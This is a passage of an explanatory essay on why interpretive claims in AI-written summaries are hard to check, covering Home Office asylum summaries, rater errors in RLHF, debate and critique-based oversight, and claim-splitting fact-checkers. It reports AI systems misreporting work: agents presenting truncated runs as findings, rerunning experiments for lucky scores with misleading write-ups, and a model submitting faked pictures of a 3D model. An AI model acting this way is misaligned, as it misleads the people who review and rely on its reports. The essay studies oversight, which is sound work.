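A language model can make this kind of rereading much faster by applying a revised rule to all forty transcripts in minutes. But a reviewer who sees only the model's finished themes may miss the remark in interview 17 and never realise that the rule needs revising. Line numbers beside each quotation don't solve this, because they lead only to remarks that the model already counted. It helps to read several transcripts before looking at the model's themes.

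### Errors with no sentence to mark

A reviewer who checks a summary sentence by sentence can miss its worst error if that error is an omission. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* that most AI summaries of videos of a car hitting a pedestrian left out the most central event. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, and 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention the collision.

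Even if every sentence in such a summary were accurate, the summary would be bad because of what it leaves out. Anyone who had watched the clip would notice the omission at once, but a reader with only the summary would have no reason to suspect it.

Omissions from interview summaries are harder to judge, because a summary of forty transcripts has to leave out nearly everything. Whether an omission is an error depends on the purpose of the summary. A summary of why nurses resigned can probably leave out complaints about the canteen, but not night shifts. Careful reviewers could disagree about matters such as parking or a delayed pay rise.

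Misplaced emphasis causes a similar problem. A summary with four paragraphs on managers and one sentence on night shifts could be accurate in every statement and still give the hospital the wrong idea of what most nurses talked about. Something like this seems to happen with summaries of online arguments. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites research by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media discussions as balanced. A summary can create that impression without any false sentences, for example by giving each side one paragraph when almost everyone who commented was on the same side.

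### When a summary changes what the reviewer remembers

A reviewer who knows the source should be able to notice what is missing or wrong in a summary, but reading the summary can change what they remember. Sim and colleagues tested this with about 330 people, who watched an animated video of an accident and later read an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading. The participants then took a recognition test on the original video.

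People who watched a video and then read an accurate summary of it got about 84% of the tested details right, compared with 45% for those who read a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), adds that participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video. It also reports that it made no difference whether they were told an AI had written the summary, how familiar they were with AI, or how much they trusted it.

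*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which people who talked to a chatbot that inserted small errors formed more false memories and remembered less correct information.

The errors in the video experiment concerned concrete details of a short scene, so we can only infer that the result applies to interpretations. People remember the gist of something longer than its details, which might protect them from a false interpretation. But a reader who remembers only that many of the nurses in forty interviews were unhappy has little basis for doubting a summary that blames their managers. To test this, researchers could have people read several interviews, show them a summary with a false explanation a day later, and then ask what most of the interviewees had complained about.

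The participants also had to rely on memory alone, whereas a workplace reviewer can usually check the record, and the experiment is a good reason to do so. Before reading the summary, the ward sister who sat through all forty interviews could also write down why she thinks the nurses left, because Claim C may influence her account if she writes it afterwards.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

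The UK Home Office decides whether asylum applicants can stay in the country. An official interviews each applicant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to turn that transcript into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, says the tool uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long surpassed by newer ones. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026.

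Asylum applicants can't see or correct the AI summaries of their own interviews, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). But they can correct the interview record itself, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.

The summaries can get a fact wrong, add a misleading interpretation or leave out something important. Suppose an applicant says that police beat his brother, that he then hid on a cousin's farm, and that he can't remember the date he crossed the border. If the summary says that police beat his uncle, a reviewer can correct it from one line of the transcript. If it describes him as "vague about his journey", it interprets one forgotten date in a way that casts doubt on his honesty. If it leaves out the beating, the decision-maker may not see why he fled.

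The Home Office tried the tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024, with 60 decision-makers using it in the first and 45 in the second. Each pilot also had a comparison group of 15. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that people with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which works out at about 49 minutes instead of 72.

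Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers did, and removed the 9% that "were deemed to be inaccurate or had missing information". The evaluation doesn't show how many of these contained errors and how many left something out, or separate wrong facts from wrong interpretations. Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23% weren't fully confident in them. That is six people if the figure comes from the 26 who answered the first survey.

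The evaluation found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from both groups, and similar proportions passed. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody screened them. The evaluation also doesn't give the size of this sample.

The Home Office interviewed users to find out whether they relied on the tool too much, and none thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people aren't always aware of what influences them, and in the video experiment a wrong summary distorted people's memories even when they knew an AI had written it. Researchers could test this better by giving some decision-makers complete summaries of closed cases and others summaries that omit an important fact, then comparing their decisions.

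Users said the summary reminded them of the basis of a claim. The order of events was similar in the video experiment, where people saw the original first and the summary a day or two later. The decision-makers could return to the transcript, but the summary had no references showing them where to look. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. Johari (2026) objects that the tool reconstructs an applicant's account without indicating where the reconstruction departs from the original.

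### Reading the transcript and checking the summary

A member of Parliament asked in April 2026 how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete AI summaries away from caseworkers. In a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. He didn't describe any check of individual summaries.

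Reading all the evidence is a safeguard, since a fact missing from the summary may do little harm if the decision-maker reads the whole transcript carefully. But Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers don't have to verify the tool's output against the original, and a decision-maker can read both documents without comparing them. They could read the summary, go through the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind, and never notice that the two differ.

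Illingworth argues that the time saving undermines the minister's assurance, since the 23 minutes are saved on reading the transcript and exist only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record". That is a little too strong, because a good summary can also help someone read faster by telling them what the case is about. The evaluation doesn't show whether decision-makers skipped pages or found their way through them more easily, and its figures are self-reported.

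Checking a summary properly would also use up some of the time it saves. Without references, a decision-maker has to search up to 50 pages for the source of each statement. To find out what the summary left out, they have to read every page.

### The 203 summaries

After the full rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries produced between April and July 2026. In the first review, 139 summaries passed and 45 failed (22% of the total). Illingworth and the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) both report these results, which come from freedom of information requests. Neither source gives a result for the other 19 summaries.

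Summaries that failed the first review or that someone had flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, or 15% of the original 203. If all 45 of the first failures went to the second review, at least 15 of them passed it, which means the specialists disagreed about at least a third of the first failures even though they had the same transcripts.

Part of the reason may be the test. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, which covers whether its facts are right. Two people can easily disagree about whether a summary is useful. Relevance, one of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary omitted the most important facts, but a low score for it can't make a summary fail. A summary could leave out the beating of the applicant's brother and still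 pass, as long as its other facts were right and the specialist thought it useful.

Open Rights Group says that both 22% and 15% are significantly higher than the 9% in the pilot, but the comparison is rough because the tests differed. The pilot specialists removed summaries with missing information, while the later form doesn't count a poor relevance score as a failure. That makes the later test more lenient about omissions, though it may be stricter about usefulness.

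The group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of the summaries, a figure based on an estimated 70,000 cases in four months. Such a small share can still give a useful estimate of the failure rate. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, they put the first-stage rate at roughly 17% to 28%, and checking 0.3% of a much larger total would narrow that range. But checking a sample doesn't correct the summaries outside it. The specialists found 30 faulty summaries, whereas if 15% of all 70,000 were faulty, there would be about 10,500.

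Decision-makers could have caught many of the rest, but few reported any. Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. He rightly warns that people under-report problems through voluntary channels, so decision-makers may have noticed more than seven faulty summaries. Even so, the Home Office learned very little from the thousands of hours people spent reading the summaries.

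The Home Office isn't planning an independent audit of its OpenAI-based asylum tools, according to Open Rights Group, but one may happen anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

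Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026) describes the Disclosure and Barring Service, which can bar people in the UK from working with children. The Service now attaches an AI-written summary to every referral, about 1,200 cases a month, but has published no accuracy figure for the summaries.

### What a signature can certify

A reviewer's signature on Claim A clearly means that they opened interview 12 and found the month. A signature on Claim C could mean that they read all forty transcripts, read five, or just thought the explanation sounded right. To be useful, it has to come with a short note giving the reviewer's interpretation of the claim, the transcripts they read and the strongest evidence they found against it. For example, a reviewer might write, "I took 'mainly' to mean most of the forty. I read ten transcripts chosen at random.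 Two nurses in them said they trusted their managers."

Even a careful note doesn't guarantee that other reviewers would agree, and a reviewer who started with the summary can't be very confident that it left out nothing important. In asylum cases, nobody signs the summary, although the official signs the decision. Alsherif and Deen argue that a human signature on the decision isn't enough, because the tool has already shaped what the official sees.

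The specialists can find omissions in a random sample if they read each transcript and list the facts that matter most to the claim before opening the summary to see which are missing. This takes longer than reading the summary first, but an organisation can do it for 203 cases even if it can't for 70,000. The Home Office could also count such omissions as failures and publish separate rates for wrong facts, wrong interpretations and missing facts. Decision-makers would then know which kind of error to look for.

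References to the transcript would help the decision-maker catch errors in what the summary says, but not omissions. If "vague about his journey" came with a page number, the decision-maker could check that page and see that the applicant had forgotten one date. But if the summary never mentions the beating, it won't include a reference to that part of the transcript.

The applicant is in the best position to notice that, because he knows what he said and which parts he thinks matter. Lawyers warned, in a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, that denying applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries might breach data protection law. Letting applicants reply would take time and require translation, and they have an obvious interest in how the summary reads. But decision-makers wouldn't have to take their word for it. If an applicant writes that the summary left out what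 the police did to his brother, and gives the page number, the decision-maker can check that as quickly as they could check a date.

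## What the difficulty does to AI training and supervision by human judgement

AI developers train models on raters' judgements of model outputs, so an error that a rater misses can affect everything the model writes afterwards, whereas an error that a Home Office official misses in an asylum summary affects one applicant.

### From ratings to training

The best-known method of training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers from a language model to the same request and choose the one they think is better. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Raters see only a small share of the answers, and the reward model scores the rest.

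A standard formula connects the choices to the scores. If answers A and B have scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

The gap between the two scores is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). The gap is zero when raters are evenly split and grows as they become more consistent.

Suppose raters compare pairs of summaries of the forty exit interviews. The summaries in each pair are equally good, except that one contains an error. In some pairs the error is a wrong month, as in Claim A. In others it is an explanation the interviews don't support, such as Claim C (that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management). Raters who notice the error choose the other summary, and raters who miss it choose at random.

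If raters notice 90% of the wrong months, they choose the correct summary 0.90 + 0.05 = 95% of the time, and the score gap is 2.94. If they notice only 20% of the unsupported explanations, they choose the correct summary 0.20 + 0.40 = 60% of the time, and the gap is 0.41. The penalty for a wrong month is about seven times the penalty for an unsupported explanation, even though the explanation could lead to a ward manager losing their job.

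The effect on the model depends on how strongly the developer trains it. In a simple version of this training, the odds of an error fall by a factor of e^gap. The table assumes that each kind of error appears in 20% of summaries before training. In the last row, raters who miss the error prefer the faulty summary 70% of the time because its explanation makes it more satisfying to read.

| Error | Raters who notice it | Correct summary wins | Score gap | Error rate after training |
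|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong month | 90% | 95% | 2.94 | 1.3% |
| Unsupported explanation | 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 14% |
| Unsupported explanation that reads well | 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 24% |

In the last case, training makes the error more common. This could happen in practice, since raters in the timing study of cited answers found answers more useful the further they departed from their sources.

The numbers in this argument are invented. A 60% majority is still correct, so a developer with enough comparisons could increase the penalty for unsupported explanations. But the reward model would also have to recognise such explanations in new summaries by comparing them with the transcripts, and it might instead learn a simpler rule, such as preferring confident wording. Developers can also train models on tasks where a program checks the answer, such as arithmetic, but Claim C has no answer key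 for a program to use.

No published study seems to have measured how often raters miss each kind of error during training, or how those misses affect the trained model. More generally, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on imperfect human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

### Answering questions with a model's help

Hiring expert raters works only until a model knows more than they do. Research on *scalable oversight* aims to help people supervise AI work that they couldn't judge well unaided. Some methods divide the work into smaller pieces, for example by summarising a book section by section, while others give the human judge help from an AI model.

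Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the second approach in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They followed a proposal called *sandwiching*, which uses tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model, and researchers then compare those answers with the experts' answers.

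Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each. They could chat with a model from the AI company Anthropic that often made mistakes. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at best, and people using the model scored 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates suggest experts would have scored at least 90% on both.

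The participants found the model more helpful with facts than with interpretation. When they asked about a story's message, it would invent things or "latch on to very weak concepts in the text". One participant wrote that the most reliable strategy was to ask for a quote containing the answer. Even a paraphrase often mentioned something distinctive that they could search for, such as a radium gun. An answer about the story's message may not contain any such word.

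The participants also accepted some false claims that sounded confident and plausible. On 89 of the 100 story questions, their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, and 12% of those answers were wrong. On the exam questions, 19% of the most confident answers were wrong.

The finding about interpretation comes from notes by a handful of people using a model that is now very old. They could only record errors they noticed, so the model may have been even worse at interpretation than they thought. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to distrust the model, but a rater who approves Claim C never gets that feedback.

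### Critiques written by a model

An AI model can also help by pointing out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters listed flaws in answers, sometimes with a model's critiques to draw on. With this help, they found more flaws of every severity and took only slightly longer, because they had more to write down. Critiques about missing information increased the most, while those about accuracy increased modestly.

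Critiques can help raters catch omissions, which are among the hardest errors to notice. If a critique points out that a summary of an accident doesn't mention the collision, the rater knows what to look for.

A critique of an abstract claim is more useful to a rater if it cites specific evidence. Suppose a summary of interviews describes nurses as distrusting their managers. If the critique is "Eight nurses said they trusted their managers", the rater can check those eight transcripts. "The summary exaggerates the distrust" may be right, but it is another abstract claim, so the rater now has two to check.

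The model also learned to write critiques from the same group of raters it was helping. If those raters rarely objected to an interpretation, the model would have had few examples of such objections to learn from. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, which could mean the critiques were good or the raters accepted them too easily.

### Debates about a passage the judge hasn't read

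In a *debate*, two experts argue for different answers and a judge picks one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debate with human debaters and hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the passage, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotes they chose to reveal. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

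The errors in consultancy and debate also had different causes. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled expert could obscure it better. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had made a mistake, which would happen less often with a more skilled debater. A comparison of human debaters with the weaker AI debaters of the time supports this expectation, since greater skill made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

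In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models debated over several rounds and swapped sides so that neither position had a built-in advantage. Judges were more often right when the debaters were more persuasive. The opposite seems to hold for consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a review of this research, describes experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

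Newer research suggests why a judge needs to hear from an opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true and false answers in conversations with people. When people were unsure, the models were as persuasive about falsehoods as about truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. A rater who hasn't read the exit interviews will usually be unsure about Claim C, so a model could probably persuade them to accept or reject it.

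Later debate studies have partly confirmed the early results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people judged more accurately after a debate, and that their most confident verdicts were more reliable. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and became less accurate in some.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had more success using debate to produce training rewards. Its judges saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument before deciding what to reward. The paper also cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the AI system, but every method worked less often as the system grew stronger.

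### What a debate could do with Claim C

The reading-comprehension questions in these experiments had definite right answers. Claim C may not have one, but a debate could still make it easier to check.

Suppose one debater says most of the forty nurses left mainly because they had lost trust in managers, and has to name 21 of them. The opponent, who has read every transcript, picks the least convincing name on the list. The judge then has to read only that nurse's transcript. If she says she left because of night shifts, the judge can see that the debater made a mistake.

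The rules would have to specify what happens next, because one bad example doesn't show that the claim about the majority is wrong. The first debater might replace that nurse with a 22nd. But each exchange is about a particular transcript, so the judge never has to search all forty. A consultant arguing for Claim C would leave out the eight nurses who trusted their managers, but an opponent can bring them up.

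A debate is less helpful when the evidence is vague or requires inference. The judge has a much smaller question to answer, but it may be just as open to interpretation. If the nurse the debaters disagree about said "in the end I stopped reporting things", both can quote her accurately, and the judge still has to decide what she meant. The debaters may also disagree about whether "mainly" requires a majority, which the judge can't settle by reading the transcripts.

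In the study of book summaries, people who had read the novels often chose short quotations that made little sense without the surrounding pages. A debater could choose such quotations on purpose, so the judge should be able to read more of the transcript than the debaters quote.

### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

Most AI systems explain their answers, but with no opponent to argue against them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied whether such explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call *error verifiability*.

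To measure it, they divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They then calculate how often raters judge the answers in each group correctly with the explanation, and average the four rates. This prevents a careless rater from scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, but will score only 0.5, the same as guessing.

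Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right about 83.6% of the answers without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference was four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that explanations did harm, but they clearly didn't help much.

For the larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters. They compared seven models on maths and factual questions, and the most accurate models tended to have the lowest error verifiability. This may be partly because a strong model gets only hard questions wrong, and the measure corrects for this only roughly.

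Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through several stages of training, including one that taught them which of two answers to prefer. For one of the models, they looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had misjudged when given no explanation. Seeing the model's explanation led raters to the right verdict 72% of the time before the preference stage, but only 60% of the time after it. The researchers suggest that this stage made the explanations for wrong answers more fluent, which removed clues that the answers were wrong. This supports the idea that training on preferences can make errors harder to see, although the raters were AI models and the errors were in maths.

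Two methods that added new information helped. For maths, a model compared the explanation with other answers to the same question and marked where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and neither did making them sound less certain when the model had low confidence.

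Both methods are harder to apply to an interpretation. The hospital could ask for ten separate summaries, and if four of them gave night shifts as the cause, it would have good reason to doubt Claim C. But if all ten gave managers as the cause, the agreement might only reflect the model's tendency to give that explanation. The other method needs a checker that can already tell whether Claim C is right.

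### Six ways to lay out a model's reasoning

The layout of an explanation also matters, and people don't always prefer the one that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to judge reasoning from GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic, or facts from several texts. They put a single error into some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it.

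| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

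More people preferred a plan than any other format, but people found the faulty step much more often in plain step-by-step reasoning. Although they thought errors were easiest to locate in a series of smaller problems, they raised the most false alarms with that format.

The percentages are rough. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so each format has at most 50 judgements, counting both correct and faulty reasoning. For the factual problems, Lim and colleagues put errors into only two of the formats, so the last column doesn't compare all six on the same problems.

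The errors were wrong calculations and false premises, each in one identifiable step. An interpretation can be wrong without such a step. For example, a model could describe all twelve nurses' criticisms accurately and still draw a conclusion that is wrong given what the other 28 said.

Even in these short problems, participants also disagreed about which step mattered most, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.11 to 0.37. If people can't agree on which step of a logic puzzle is decisive, they will probably find it even harder to agree on which of forty interviews matter most to Claim C.

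### Research reports written by AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as code, now run experiments and write up the results. A reviewer has to check the report against a mass of data, code and logs, and the report's conclusion is usually an interpretation of them.

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on its own work. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

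An AI can misinterpret a number that it reports correctly. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who checked the 22% against the logs would have found it correct, and would have had to ask why the runs failed in order to reject the finding.

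In a harder case, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a new training technique. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance produce a better-looking score. One write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other didn't mention them. The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but people still had to check every result.

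We would expect this behaviour if training penalised false details more than misleading impressions. But the tests don't show what caused it, and Owen and Bye say they can't tell how much of it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models and again graded their work by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities fell short.

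Epoch's staff could catch the misread failures and the oversold methods because they know the work and were willing to grade it by hand. A client who received only the finished report would have much less information to judge it by. The scores are also easy to misread, since a report that meets 65% of the standards may fail the most important one, such as whether its main conclusion follows from the data.

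### Leaving the checking to AI

People's difficulty in checking abstract claims may not matter much if AI models can check them instead. A model can read forty transcripts in minutes without getting bored. In the earlier example, a full check of Claim C took 20 units of effort and was worth only 4. If an AI checker cut the effort to 0.5, the check would be worth doing even if it still caught only 40% of the errors. A developer could also use AI checkers to rate far more training examples than people could.

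Claude 3 Opus missed too many unsupported claims about novels to replace human readers, but AI checkers have improved a great deal since then. For training, a checker only has to pick the better of two answers often enough.

However, someone has to test how good the checker is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. People compare each piece of work with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), says that the Center also tried AI graders, adjusted to agree with people's judgements of older models. These graders ranked the newer models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 by almost three times and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half times.

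In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model. A grader could discover this only by opening the model itself. A human or AI checker who approves Claim C because the summary is well written makes the same mistake as a grader who relies on the pictures. Both checkers need to go back to the transcripts to verify the claim.

A checker's confidence is only a partial guide to whether its verdict is right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes accepting an AI judge's verdict when the judge is confident and passing the doubtful cases on. But it warns against letting any automated judge have the final say on important decisions, because some of the confident verdicts were wrong.

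For some interpretive questions, people can't agree on what a good verdict would be. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model legal cases that human judges had already decided in an experiment. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges, and its decisions closely resembled those of students. Whether that makes it a better judge depends on how free judges should be to depart from the letter of the law. An AI checker that required an explicit statement of distrust from every nurse would be similarly consistent, but a ward sister might still think it had misunderstood the interviews.

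AI checkers will therefore probably reduce the number of claims that people need to check, but the remaining checks will still take a lot of work. Suppose a checker has approved thousands of claims like Claim C. If people thoroughly check 30 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At 20 hours per claim, those 30 checks would take 600 hours. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 error-free checks, or 6,000 hours, unless people find a quicker way to check each claim.

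## Breaking an abstract claim into parts that can be checked

One way to speed up checking is to split a text into short claims and check each separately. This is now the standard method for automatic fact-checking, and it works well for texts that are mostly lists of facts, such as biographies. It works much less well for Claim C (that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management), because splitting the claim into facts can lose the "mainly because" that connects them.

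### Split, retrieve, judge, combine

The method became popular through FActScore, a test of biographies written by language models. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used four steps:

1. Split the biography into atomic claims.
2. Retrieve passages from the source, in this case Wikipedia, that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether the passages support the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

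If a biography contains 30 atomic claims and Wikipedia supports 24 of them, its score is 80%. Scoring each claim separately is fairer than judging whole sentences, because 40% of the sentences from the version of ChatGPT tested mixed supported and unsupported claims. Biographies from that version, which newer models have long since replaced, scored 58%.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4. The best automated versions estimated a model's overall score to within two percentage points, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. These estimates are good enough for comparing models, but they don't help a reviewer who needs the right verdict on a particular claim.

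Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies because these mostly fit the assumptions, and they warn that the score doesn't apply to nuanced or debatable facts. Claim C breaks all three assumptions, because careful checkers can disagree about whether the source supports it, it matters far more than the month in which one nurse resigned, and the nurses contradict one another.

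Methods for splitting text into atomic claims also differ in how finely they divide it. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method split biographies into 20.2 claims on average and another into 32.9. One unsupported claim would lower a biography's share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points under the first method and 3 under the second.

### What Claimify leaves out

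Splitting can go wrong before any checking starts, because an extracted claim may not mean what the original sentence meant. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft tool that extracts a claim only when its meaning is clear. A language model works through each sentence in three stages:

- *Selection.* The model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable, and cuts the unverifiable parts out of the others.
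- *Disambiguation.* If a sentence has several possible readings, the model looks for the right one in the context. If readers would probably still disagree, it drops the whole sentence.
- *Decomposition.* The model splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted followed from the original text. It also matched human annotators on whether a sentence contained a factual claim 92% of the time, more often than the five other methods tested.

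But Claimify removes many interpretations on purpose. It kept part of a sentence about Islamic calligraphy, the statement that its styles and scripts developed over time and across regions, but cut the part about their "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization". The annotators' guidelines also classed interpretations as unverifiable, and high-level conclusions to the preceding sentences as usually containing no factual claim. Claim C is such a conclusion, so Claimify's accuracy depends partly on leaving out sentences like it.

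This makes sense for a fact-checker, which would otherwise have to guess what a sentence means. But a reader who sees that every extracted claim passed may assume that the interpretation passed too.

Other systems replace an opinion with the fact that somebody expressed it. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) turn "Critics described the movie as thrilling" into "Critics expressed a positive view". Similarly, "nurses described their managers as untrustworthy" would become a claim about what the nurses said. A checker can look up what they said, but that doesn't show whether they left because of distrust.

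### Claim C in pieces

Suppose the hospital's summary gives three correct counts: 12 of the 40 nurses criticised managers, 23 mentioned night shifts and 8 said they trusted managers. It then ends with Claim C. Suppose also that at least one nurse says outright that she had lost trust in her manager. The summary's score then depends on how the system handles Claim C.

| Treatment of Claim C | Claims checked | Claims supported | Score |
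|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it whole | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Split it into "staff left" and "some staff had lost trust in management" | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Split it the same way, but add "loss of trust was the main reason" | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Drop it as an interpretation | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Every row scores the same summary, whose main finding lacks support, yet two of the four treatments give the summary a perfect score. Even when the system keeps the link between distrust and leaving, the summary scores 83% and looks mostly right, because the main finding counts no more than the number of nurses who mentioned night shifts.

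The link between the parts is also a claim and needs its own evidence. If Claim C is true, some staff must have lost trust, so a checker who refutes that part has refuted Claim C. But confirming both parts doesn't confirm Claim C, because staff may have left, and some may have lost trust, without one being the main cause of the other. Splitting a claim therefore helps a checker more in refuting a false interpretation than in confirming a true one.

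*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covered that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also found mixed evidence on whether splitting makes checking more accurate. Formal methods do better with arithmetic. One system that checked financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92.

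The problem also affects claims that aren't about causes. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley that scored 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supported each fact in it. The paragraph was still misleading because it didn't make clear which person each fact was about. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a test built from texts in which each claim is correct but the overall story is wrong. For example, "she argued with her manager" and "she handed in her notice" may both be true, but putting them in the wrong order makes the argument look like the reason she left.

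One remedy is to record how the parts are related. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), a language model lists the atomic claims along with a logical formula and any causal links between them. For the claim that a policy reduced unemployment and raised wages in 2024, the parts might cover unemployment, wages and the date, and the formula would require all of them to be true. This works only if the parts include the claim that the policy caused the changes. If they include only the fall in unemployment and the rise in wages, the formula could be satisfied even if the policy had no effect.

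The hospital could instead state the missing link as a claim and split that claim into parts. It would need forty claims, one for each nurse, of the form "this nurse's chief reason for leaving was X", and one more claim that the chief reason was a loss of trust in managers for at least 21 of them. A checker can compare each of the forty claims with a single transcript and settle the last one by counting. This tests Claim C itself, though it takes far more work than checking three counts, and each nurse's chief reason is still a matter of judgement.

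### Summaries built in layers

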